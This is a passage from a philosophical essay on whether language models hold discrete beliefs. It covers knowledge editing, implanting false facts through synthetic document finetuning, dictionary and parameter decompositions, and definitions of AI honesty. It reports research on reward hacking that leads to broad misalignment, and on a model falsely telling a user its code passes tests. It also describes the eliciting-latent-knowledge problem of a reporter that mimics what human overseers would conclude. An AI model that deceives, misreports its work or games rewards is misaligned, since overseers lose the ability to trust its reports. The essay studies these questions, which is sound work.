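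Hu and colleagues measured $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer of every model, most values were close to zero but some were not. The values were more tightly concentrated around zero in larger models. This is superposition in the sense interpretability researchers use, but not in van Gelder's stronger sense.

A few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues think such facts are closely related, since both men were native Russian speakers. But their other example is Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from different companies. A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end in the same characters,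 so early in the network the activation at a name's last token mostly reflects those characters. The two men would then share a key in that layer, which doesn't mean the model has merged its beliefs about them.

Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. Their derivation shows that overlapping keys are enough to make errors accumulate in one matrix treated as a linear table. It leaves out what later layers do with those errors, and a model could also break for other reasons.

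### Teaching a false fact

Another approach is to teach the model the fact through text, as it might have learned it originally. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false fact for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts included plausible reports of recent events and absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

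"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" tests whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. One of the claims was that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. A model that believes this should use it when writing code for a smart oven, and even when estimating a bakery's oven maintenance costs.

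AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one consequence of the fact without the others. Prompted models used the fact in related tasks but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. SDF did well on both counts except with the most implausible facts. Letting another model (Qwen3-32B) reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference to the SDF results.

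Slocum and colleagues held the amount of training text fixed and varied its diversity. Training on paraphrases of a single description was enough for the model to answer direct questions as if the false fact were true, but training on diverse documents greatly improved its use of the fact in other tasks. If the model stored the belief as one sentence that every process could consult, as the robot stores its sentence about water, repeating the sentence should have worked equally well for all these uses. The result fits better with the view that the belief depends on many connections, which training has to build one context at a time.

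The model also did not express the new belief in every context. After SDF, it used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Either the old belief survived beside the new one, or the model has no single state that means "gravity follows an inverse cube law" and guides its behaviour generally.

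Probing the activations also gave mixed results. Linear probes trained to separate true from false statements classified many implanted facts as true, whether implanted by prompting or by SDF. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on these and 20 ordinary facts, holding out one topic at a time. They included the implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

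SDF usually changes weights through adapters, low-rank matrices added to the model's own. Even rank-one adapters, which have the same form as a ROME edit, implanted beliefs strongly when trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. Subtracting the adapter restores the original model exactly, and so removes the implanted belief. But this requires a record of the weight change, and nobody has such a record for the beliefs a model acquired together in its original training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examines whether such a change still works when added to another version of the model, which would be better evidence than removability that the change is a unit in its own right.

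### The newest implants

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 different false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact. They then put a new fact in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Using the Jacobian lens, they found words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model's middle layers when it processed a false fact in the tag, but hardly any in the trained model's. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believed.

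Anyone can add or remove beliefs stated in a prompt tag one at a time by editing the tag. They are easy to separate only because their content is in the prompt and not in the weights, so they aren't standing beliefs. They also hold up less well than beliefs instilled by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) when the user pushes back.

Sutradhar and Roger also checked for damage by asking models whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities, such as Hogwarts, were real. Models trained by SDF on one fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, though their scores on three standard capability tests hardly changed. A false fact about baking has no bearing on whether Hogwarts is real. Slocum and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind in a model taught a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model mentioned the drug when asked about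 careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

Adding a new belief to a model seems to be easier than replacing an existing one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that describe reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The documents were supposed to prevent models that learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The models described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF steers later learning predictably when it adds an association and unpredictably when it overrides one.

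### Dividing the weights

SAEs split up activations, and parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights, which makes it a more natural way to look for standing beliefs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input.

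The choice between decompositions depends largely on the last requirement. The two-by-two identity matrix, which copies its input, is the sum of one component that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. It is also the sum of two components that copy along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both sums are exact. If each input lies along one of the original axes, the first description needs one component per input and the second needs two, so the first is preferred. If inputs point in all directions, there is no reason to prefer either.

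Apollo Research, which published the early version, reported that it largely recovered the known mechanisms of small test networks, but only after much tuning, and that it still mixed some of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides the weights into rank-one pieces and trains a function to predict which pieces matter on each input, testing the predictions by randomly removing the others. Its rules leave open how to count components. In one small network, 50 pieces were always needed together, and the paper treats them as a single component.

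Goodfire, the company that released this second version, says it is far more stable than the first on test networks. The evidence from language models is less encouraging. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) apply a third version to a small language model. They compare runs from different random seeds by matching each direction or component to its closest counterpart and averaging the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for one of the two directions that make up each component and 0.32 for whole components. These scores are not directly comparable with the share of SAE latents that match across seeds. Whole components are also harder to match, since two rank-one components whose corresponding directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 score only 0.49 overall. Still, none of this shows that dividing the weights gives a more stable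 list than dividing the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey doubt that there is one correct list, and suggest that a whole space of decompositions may be equally faithful to the network's mechanisms.

### Interference or inference?

ROME and SDF both change other beliefs along with the target, but this alone isn't evidence against separate vehicles. Egan's version of Henry's case shows that a believer who loses one belief rationally loses others with it. The failure of these tools is also weak evidence that no better tool could succeed. The side effects are evidence against separability only if they come from shared storage rather than rational revision, and several controls can help distinguish the two.

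One way to separate interference from inference is to choose test questions by both their logical connection to the edit and the storage they share with it. The rules of Cohen and colleagues sort facts by whether they follow from the edit, and $p$ measures the shared storage. Facts that share storage with the edit but have no logical connection to it should change only through interference, while facts that are logically connected but share little storage should change only through inference. Comparing related with unrelated facts is not enough, because a model may store related facts close together.

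Another way to separate leakage from the consequences of the edited fact is to repeat the edit in a different layer. Leakage depends on the keys, which differ between layers, whereas the consequences of Prince having a brother are the same whichever layer is edited. Hase and colleagues found that edits work in nearly every layer of GPT-J. Experimenters can also implant true facts by the same method, as Slocum and colleagues did for their probes, to see which changes come from the training itself.

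The strongest control would be to remove the fact that connects the edited belief to the belief expected to change with it. For example, a model that learns of Prince's new brother should revise its account of the siblings' professions only if it knows the brother's profession. If the account changes just as much in a model that lacks that fact, inference didn't cause the change.

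## Whether belief vehicles are artifacts of the decomposition

An edit that removed one belief and left every unrelated belief alone would be good evidence that the belief had its own vehicle. No tool so far is that precise, and one explanation is that networks have no belief vehicles to remove. A sceptic can argue for this as follows:

1. To believe something is to have a discrete internal vehicle with that content.
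2. In a neural network, the discrete vehicles would be the latents of a dictionary.
3. Which latents there are depends on the analyst's choices, such as dictionary size, sparsity and random seed.
4. Whatever depends on the analyst's choices in this way is not a state of the network.

The last three premises imply that a network has no belief vehicles. Together with the first, they imply that it has no beliefs. Someone who rejects only the first premise can agree that the network has no belief vehicles and still credit it with beliefs.

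### Beliefs without vehicles

Dispositionalists deny that beliefs need discrete vehicles, and so do interpretationists, who hold that a system believes *p* if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour says so. Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) is the best-known defence of a view of this kind. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. A picture of black and white bars covered in random specks can be described as "bars, with these exceptions", which is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, so the bars are real, although no single dot is a bar. Similarly, someone who knows what a chess player wants and believes can predict her moves with far less information than someone who tracks her neurons, and Dennett thinks this saving is enough to make the beliefs real.

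Dennett also describes a belief with no vehicle. A designer criticized a rival's chess program for thinking it should get its queen out early, but no line of the program contained this rule. The tendency came from many rules working together, so the program held the "belief" tacitly. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a program that consults stored rules also needs a process to read and apply them, and that process can't always depend on further rules.

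Tacit knowledge is a problem for a common way of estimating how many features a model has. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for just over half of London's boroughs. If the model can name the others, we can conclude that the dictionary missed features for them only on the strong hypothesis that a model represents everything it knows by directions that each have one understandable meaning. Latents such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge support a weaker claim, that models represent many things this way. Even a real direction might not have a meaning that anyone could read from text, just as the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times stands for nothing in the program's input or output.

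Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, asks whether the structure of a person's thoughts has to reappear in the vehicles that explain them. Defenders of a language of thought say it does, while connectionists allow for other explanations. In the first premise, the sceptic takes a side in this dispute without arguing for it.

The sceptic's best reply is that interpretation also depends on the analyst. Dennett allows that two people may see different patterns in the same noisy picture, each treating as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. Both may predict well, and no further fact makes one of them right. He accepts the same result for beliefs. Anyone who gives up vehicles because they are indeterminate and adopts Dennett's view instead must also accept some indeterminacy about what the system believes.

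### Clusters, polytopes and subspaces

The concept of a vehicle does not require that it be a latent. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) proposed that vehicles are clusters of activation vectors. His proposal applies first to networks that sort inputs into categories. After training, the hidden-layer vectors for correctly sorted inputs often form clusters, and on this view each cluster is a vehicle. Shea returned to the question of how to individuate vehicles in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

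Shea's thesis starts from the idea that a description of vehicles should abstract from particular weights and activation patterns, capture how the network performs its task, apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain why the network is right about new inputs. Clusters do well on the last point because new inputs often land in existing clusters, so the network treats them like familiar inputs that share a relevant property. The hidden layer of NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted English text into speech sounds, separated vowels from consonants on the way to identifying individual sounds. Andy Clark had discussed this kind of cluster analysis in a 1993 book.

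Clusters may just be the structure that theorists find easiest to see. Shea correctly replies that the next layer treats nearby points similarly whatever its weights are, and that no other arrangement guarantees this. But a trained network has particular weights, and the groups that matter to it may not be the clusters an analyst sees. For example, if the next layer uses only the first of two coordinates, it treats (0, 0) and (0, 100) identically and (0, 0) and (1, 0) differently.

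The number of clusters also depends on the analyst's choices. The cluster analysis of NETtalk paired each point with its nearest neighbour, then grouped the pairs, and so on until all the points formed a single tree. Vowels and consonants are large branches of this tree, with finer phonetic categories below them, and cutting it lower gives more clusters. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries and that one network may need several levels of description.

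A more serious difficulty is that a language model represents many things at once. Thirty independent yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, and each combination could have its own clump. A list of those clumps would leave out what all the French texts have in common, which is the kind of fact vehicles are supposed to explain.

*Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks* (Azhar, 2014) proposes that the vehicles are polytopes, flat-sided regions of a hidden layer's state space. Azhar defines their content by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and argues that this solves the disjunction problem.

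Interpretability researchers have also proposed using polytopes that don't depend on a seed or a sparsity penalty. A ReLU neuron is inactive on one side of a flat boundary in its input space and active on the other. The neurons of a layer divide the layer's input space into regions, the polytopes, and within each one the layer computes a single linear function plus a constant.

In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, suppose that three later neurons each read along one of the feature directions and ignore anything up to 0.25. Their boundaries divide the plane into seven regions. All three neurons are off in the middle region, one is on in each of three others, and two are on in each of the remaining three. There are more regions than features, and "the first feature alone" and "the first two together" fall in different regions, so polytopes have the same problem with combinations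 as clusters. *Interpreting Neural Networks Through the Polytope Lens* suggests in its discussion that pictures of sunny days might share the on-or-off state of some subset of neurons. That would recover what the pictures have in common, but finding the right subset is itself a decomposition problem.

The regions also get smaller as the analyst takes more of the later layers into account. Many language models, including GPT-2, use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so they have no sharp boundaries between regions.

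Subspaces of several dimensions are probably the best alternative to latents. Representations of the days of the week seem to share a plane, and SAEs trained with different seeds sometimes find the same region while dividing it differently. But a stable region of 450 dimensions is much too large to be the vehicle of one belief. Researchers who reject latents as the vehicles are probably right that latents have no special status, but the sceptic can make the same argument against each alternative.

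### Convergence on atomic features

Defenders of atomic features argue that disagreement between dictionaries doesn't show that features are artifacts of the decomposition. They think small or overly sparse dictionaries merge features, and that better ones will converge on the network's own set of features. Peng and colleagues offer a uniqueness theorem and evidence from two embedding models to support this view.

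This defence works best for common features, since many rarer latents don't persist as dictionaries grow. The theorem also requires features that vary in strength, and a feature that represents a yes-or-no matter may not. Some latents therefore don't depend on the analyst's choices. But the sceptic only has to claim that the latents that might be vehicles of beliefs depend on those choices, and nobody has shown that these latents are among the stable ones.

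There is also evidence of convergence between models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses, larger and more capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. A follow-up by Gröger and colleagues found that chance similarities also increase as models grow. When they controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but some agreement about local structure remained.

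Even perfect agreement of this kind would not show which dictionary is right. The comparison uses a table of similarities between inputs, in the simplest case the dot products of their activation vectors. If two models had the same table of dot products, one model's activation vectors would be a rotated or reflected copy of the other's. Any dictionary for one model, transformed in the same way, would fit the other equally well, so the models would share every rival decomposition along with the right one, if there is one.

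### Several true descriptions of one network

As stated, the sceptic's premise that whatever depends on the analyst's choices is not a state of the network is too strong, because a description can depend on a choice and still describe something real. French maps once measured longitude from Paris and put the city at 0 degrees, while British maps measured it from Greenwich and put the city a little over 2 degrees east. Both were right about the same location. Similarly, "latent 12 is active, given this dictionary" can be true of a network even though it depends on the choice of dictionary.

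Williams and colleagues hold a similar, pluralist view, under which feature splitting is not necessarily a problem. In one of their examples, a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation and a process in which ion channels open and close in another.

The sceptic can reply that an exact rule converts longitudes from one meridian to another, and physiologists can say which ion channels are involved in which firing, but dictionaries usually lack such links. Each dictionary leaves out a different part of the activations, and the small dictionary's "transform" latent was not equivalent to the five latents that seemed to make it up. Whether Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator also shouldn't depend on the size of a dictionary.

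The coordinate comparison still suggests a better version of the sceptic's premise, since some facts about Paris, such as its distance from London, don't depend on the choice of meridian.

### The invariance test

Under the invariance test, an aspect of the description counts as real if it is the same in every adequate decomposition. The three directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ in the plane give a case small enough to work out completely. Suppose that every state of the layer has one or two features active, each at strength 1, and that the six possible states are equally common. The six activation vectors then form a regular hexagon.

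Dictionary A contains the three original directions, and dictionary B contains their opposites, $-w_1$, $-w_2$ and $-w_3$. The three original directions add up to zero, so

$$w_1 + w_2 = -w_3, \qquad w_1 = (-w_2) + (-w_3).$$

| State | Active in A | Active in B |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $w_1$ | $-w_2$ and $-w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | $w_2$ | $-w_1$ and $-w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $w_3$ | $-w_1$ and $-w_2$ |
| $w_1 + w_2$ | $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $-w_3$ |
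| $w_1 + w_3$ | $w_1$ and $w_3$ | $-w_2$ |
| $w_2 + w_3$ | $w_2$ and $w_3$ | $-w_1$ |

Both dictionaries are exact and use 1.5 latents per state on average. No other three-entry dictionary does as well. If "adequate" means among the best dictionaries of this size, the test has to compare A and B.

A and B give different numbers of active features in every state, so that number fails the test. But $w_1$ is active in A exactly when $-w_1$ is inactive in B. Both dictionaries therefore describe the layer as making the same three yes-or-no distinctions, and they differ in which answer counts as "active".

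Linear readouts also pass. If $x$ is the activation vector and $u$ is any direction, then

$$x \cdot u = \sum_i f_i\,(w_i \cdot u)$$

for every exact dictionary with strengths $f_i$ and directions $w_i$. The terms in the sum differ between dictionaries, but the total does not.

The remaining disagreement would matter for belief. Suppose that $w_1$ is active when a text says that a door is locked. An analyst with dictionary A would say that the layer represents the door as locked in three of the six states and does not represent whether it is locked in the other three. An analyst with dictionary B might say that the layer represents the door as *not* locked in those other three and does not represent whether it is locked in the first three. Lacking a belief that the door is locked is different from believing that it is unlocked, but the six vectors do not distinguish between the two.

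A later neuron that reads along $w_1$ with a threshold of 0.25 doesn't settle the choice between A and B either. It is on in exactly the three states where $w_1$ is active under A, which are also the three where $-w_1$ is inactive under B.

The result depends heavily on what counts as adequate. If one-feature states are twice as common as two-feature states, A uses 1.33 latents on average and B uses 1.67, so B drops out. Everything in A then passes the test because no other adequate list remains. If six entries are allowed, each state can have its own latent, and each of the three distinctions becomes a group of three latents. If any list that reproduces the vectors is adequate, only the vectors and what can be calculated from them pass the test.

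If an analyst picks the standard for choosing a decomposition after seeing which latents it favours, the choice is no evidence that those latents are the network's own vehicles. The training objective is no better as a standard, because a penalty on active latents would merge features even if the network kept them separate. The best candidate is a standard based on how the network uses its states, tested by interventions. That standard can rule out many dictionaries, but the neuron above shows that it may leave more than one.

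The invariance test therefore supports neither side completely. Readouts and distinctions can be independent of the decomposition even if the list of latents is not, so the sceptic is wrong to conclude that nothing about a network's representations is independent of it. But a defender of discrete tokening needs something more like the list to be independent too.

### Re-identifying vehicles in brains

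Neuroscientists have long used an informal version of this test, though it has critics. Some philosophers take a pragmatic view of what brain states represent but hold that the vehicles are real, because researchers keep finding the same patterns of activity by different methods. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace asks what makes two patterns the same.

Researchers can genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green. They identify a group of neurons that glows during some behaviour, then look for the same group later or in another animal. They never find exactly the same neurons with exactly the same connections, because connections differ between brains and change over time within one brain. The researchers must therefore decide which similarities matter, such as the arrangement of the neurons, their connections to one another, or the areas they send signals to.

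Mace considers other ways to show that a vehicle is real and finds that they lead back to this problem. Researchers can't know that an instrument detects real vehicles unless they already know which vehicles are real. Manipulating a pattern shows that something in it has effects, but not exactly what. An SAE is such an instrument, and researchers can't fully check it against a language model's true features because it is their main evidence for what those features are.

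Neuroscientists describe the patterns coarsely, smoothing out the timing of signals or averaging over a group of animals until the same pattern reappears. Mace adapts Shea's four conditions to say when this is reasonable. But a coarse description may lump together different vehicles, omit details that matter, or describe a pattern that the researchers' own methods produced. Mace concludes that the strategy vindicates neuroscientific practice but not realism about vehicles.

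Counting two latents as the same when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7 is also a coarse description. Loosening the threshold never reduces agreement, so agreement alone is weak evidence for realism.

The argument is that re-identification is not enough to establish that vehicles are real, which is a weaker claim than that they are not real. Researchers can also copy a network exactly, run the same input twice and record every activation, so changing connections and imprecise instruments are much smaller obstacles than they are in brains. They still need a criterion of similarity, and Mace, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, points out that things are only ever similar in some respect. A theory of what vehicles do has to specify which respects matter. There would be some reason to trust such a theory if it correctly predicted the results of interventions that were not used to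 choose it.

### From concepts to propositions

Even if defenders of atomic features are right that every network has one correct list of latents, most of those latents would still stand for concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, not propositions, such as that the bridge is large.

As with the latents for fish and eggs, knowing all the active concepts may leave the propositions open. Suppose that a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. If the network added the four concept vectors together, the sum would be the same as for a text that had Greg in France and Anna in Italy:

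$$g + i + a + f = g + f + a + i.$$

A language model can avoid this because it has a separate activation vector for each token. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Feng and colleagues in which the model seems to connect "Greg" with "Italy" by giving their vectors matching values in a part of the space called the binding subspace. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third checks which names and countries match. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

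If this is right, the vehicle of the proposition is a relation between two vectors, and no dictionary entry has to stand for it. The particular values are presumably arbitrary as long as they match, and whether they match is the kind of fact that could pass the invariance test.

Shea holds that an active cluster has a complete content, such as that the current input is a vowel, although no part of the cluster stands for the input. This content can be true or false, so the cluster is like a proposition in this respect. A latent for French text might similarly represent that the current input is French. But such states can only represent things about whatever the network is processing. Believing that Paris is in France requires a way to represent Paris that doesn't depend on Paris being the current input.

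Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, locate factual knowledge in connections between features. On their account, a model has a concept of Michael Jordan if it has a feature that unifies different descriptions of him and has the right effects. To understand that he is a basketball player, it must also connect that feature to the one for basketball players. If the connection is the belief, a complete list of features would include the components of the model's beliefs but not the beliefs themselves.

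Even a latent for a whole proposition would not show what attitude the model takes to that proposition. A model can represent winning a chess game as a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Some latents may not represent anything in this sense. Claude's "sycophancy" latent is active when the model flatters someone, but a model, like a person, can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

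### Four standards for belief

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein have proposed four standards for calling an internal state of a language model a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state should generally be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logical relations, so that a state that assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should not assign 0.8 to "Paris is not in France".
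- **Uniformity:** the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, from geography to baking.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in producing its behaviour.

The Golden Gate Bridge latent affects the model's behaviour, but accuracy and coherence hardly apply to it, because a bridge is neither true nor false. The model that Slocum and colleagues taught a false law of gravity is a harder case, because a state that guided its calculations but not its error-checking would meet the use criterion only moderately well.

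Williams and colleagues quote Herrmann and Levinstein as saying that these requirements come in degrees. A state that meets more of them is more belief-like, and no threshold marks where belief begins. This graded view fits the evidence better than discrete tokening does. It also weakens the sceptic's argument, because none of the four requirements refers to a discrete vehicle or a dictionary. Researchers can test a readout taken directly from the activations against them, and its value doesn't depend on which dictionary anyone trains.

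But the choice of readout also depends on the analyst. Probes trained on different sets of true and false statements can learn different directions, and Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that existing probes generalized poorly. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and used interventions to check that the directions they found affected the model's answers. Unlike with the choice of $\lambda$, the four standards give a reason to prefer one readout to another. For example, a probe that works only for statements about cities fails the uniformity standard.

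## Honesty criteria stated in terms of internal states

Under most definitions of honesty for AI systems, a model lies when it says one thing and believes another, so an assessor has to find out what the model believes to tell whether it is lying. These definitions differ on what counts as a belief, and that determines whether the assessor has to find a separate representational vehicle for each belief.

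### What the definitions require

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it "only makes statements that it believes", and truthful if nearly all its statements are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes honesty as "consistency between model outputs and its internal beliefs", which suggests looking inside the model.

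Other definitions rely on behaviour or on probabilities. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a world model that assigns probabilities to possible facts. They call an answer honest if no other answer is more probable according to that world model.

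Ward and colleagues define deception rather than honesty. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarizes it, a system deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person has a false belief about the claim, and the system does not believe the claim. In the paper's example, a war game, player S has strong or weak forces and must defend or retreat, and player T attacks only if S retreats. S defends even when weak. If T never attacked, S would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak, so S defends in order to stop T from attacking. This test of intention uses only what S would do.

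These definitions classify bluffs differently. For example, a model might tell a user that a program passes its tests when the program fails them and the model has no belief about whether it passes.

| Definition | Verdict on the bluff |
|---|---|
| *Truthful AI* | Not honest, since the model doesn't believe what it says |
| Ren and colleagues | Not a lie, since the statement contradicts no belief |
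| Friedl and colleagues | Honest, if the model thinks passing and failing equally likely |
| Ward and colleagues | Deceptive, if the model intends to influence what the user does and the user believes it |

Ren and colleagues' honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie. A model whose answers never agreed with one another would therefore get a perfect score, although Ren and colleagues report cases of "no belief" separately.

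Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, the honest answer can also depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "the program passes", 0.3 to "it fails because it is too slow" and 0.3 to "it fails because it gives wrong results". If asked which of the three is true, the model should say that the program passes, but if asked only whether it passes or fails, the model should say that it fails, because the two kinds of failure have a combined probability of 0.6. Friedl and colleagues note that someone could ask for the model's probabilities instead, which would need a different definition of honesty.

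None of these definitions requires counting the model's beliefs, or requires each belief to have its own vehicle. Two depend on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues' definition needs only the probabilities for the question at hand. *Representation Engineering* comes closest to requiring a vehicle, but its "internal belief" could also be a value calculated from the whole activation vector. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model assesses to be true. That is right for definitions in terms of internal states, but an assessor can still apply the behavioural ones.

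### Reporting a belief that has no vehicle

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecasts look good to people. If a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, the forecast may look fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must in some sense know about the screen, or it couldn't forecast the picture. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal states.

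In Christiano and colleagues' simplified case, the predictor is a network of variables linked by probabilities. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is at that point. No single variable represents "the diamond is in the vault", but a reporter could check all the points inside the vault and give the right answer. This reporter, called the direct translator, would honestly report a belief that has no vehicle of its own.

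But other reporters can do equally well in training. One is the human simulator, which answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would conclude. People can only label the cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters agree. They disagree when the robber makes the camera show a false scene.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any agent over another that does equally well in training, then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability to give feedback in training.

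Christiano and colleagues had already looked for structural differences that would rule out the human simulator. One idea was to penalize reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late, because the predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can forecast the video. In their counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. For the same reason, an assessor can't assume that an early layer of a language model holds the model's own view instead of its forecast of the user's view.

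### The same state in two dictionaries

A simpler criterion could use a dictionary of latents and count a model as dishonest if it says that its code passes while a latent labelled "this code fails" is active. A small example shows the problem with this criterion. Suppose a layer has four orthogonal features, for code, failure, French and poetry, each with strength 1 when active. The layer has six equally common states: four with a single feature active, one with code and failure active together, and one with French and poetry active together. The model is in the code-and-failure state when it tells the user that its program passes.

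Each of two dictionaries has five entries, one for each feature and one for a combination.

| State | Active in dictionary 1 | Active in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code and failure | "this code fails" | "code" and "failure in general" |
| French and poetry | "French" and "poetry" | "French poetry" |
| Any single feature | that feature | that feature |

Both dictionaries reproduce every state exactly, with seven latent activations in total across the six states. The total strength of the active latents is also the same, so the dictionaries have equal loss for any $\lambda$. No dictionary with five entries can reproduce the states exactly with fewer activations, because the six states point in six different directions and at least one must be a sum of entries.

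An assessor with dictionary 1 will find the model dishonest, but an assessor with dictionary 2 will not, because dictionary 2 has no latent for "this code fails". The model, its activations and its statement are the same in both cases.

If the states weren't equally common, one dictionary would have a lower loss, but which one would depend on the text used to train the SAEs, and whether the model lied about its program shouldn't depend on that. Suppose that French poetry is more common than failing code in the training text. Dictionary 2 then has the lower loss, and the assessor clears the model. An assessor who trained the SAEs on coding transcripts would probably get dictionary 1 and the opposite verdict.

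The assessor with dictionary 2 could treat "code" and "failure in general" as equivalent to "this code fails" whenever both are active. But a model that had written a working program for handling failed payments might be in the same state, and it would then count as lying too. Dictionary 1 has the same problem, because its combined latent would also be active for the payments program, whatever its label. The state contains only the two concepts, and the label adds the claim that the code fails.

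### Requiring agreement between dictionaries

An assessor could apply the invariance test to verdicts, finding a model dishonest only if it meets the criterion for dishonesty under every adequate dictionary, and calling the case indeterminate if it meets the criterion under only some of them. This correctly classifies the present case as indeterminate.

Requiring every dictionary to agree would leave a great many cases indeterminate. Only about half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries were stable across random seeds, and latents for whole propositions may not be among the stable ones. Adding a dictionary can turn a verdict into "indeterminate" but never the reverse, so a developer that didn't want its model found dishonest could train more dictionaries until one disagreed.

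An honesty criterion also needs a rule for indeterminate cases. If it counts them as honest, it will miss many lies, and if it counts them as suspicious, it may flag a large share of what the model says.

### A probe for one proposition

An assessor can avoid dictionaries by training a supervised probe, a linear classifier that separates activations in cases where the code fails from activations in cases where it doesn't. In the small example, the probe could read along the direction halfway between code and failure. The reading is 1.41 when both are present, 0.71 when only one is, and 0 in the other states, so a threshold of 1 picks out the code-and-failure state.

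The probe still can't distinguish failing code from the payments program if both produce the same vector. If the vectors differ somewhere, labelled examples of both kinds would let the probe learn the difference, which is an advantage over a dictionary learned without labels.

But labels can be ambiguous even when they are all correct. Friedl and colleagues discuss an AI trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The training data don't determine whether the AI learns to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion, which differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. A probe trained on the same labels has the same problem if the model represents both whether the program fails and what a reviewer would say about it. An assessor would most need the probe to detect the bugs that reviewers miss.

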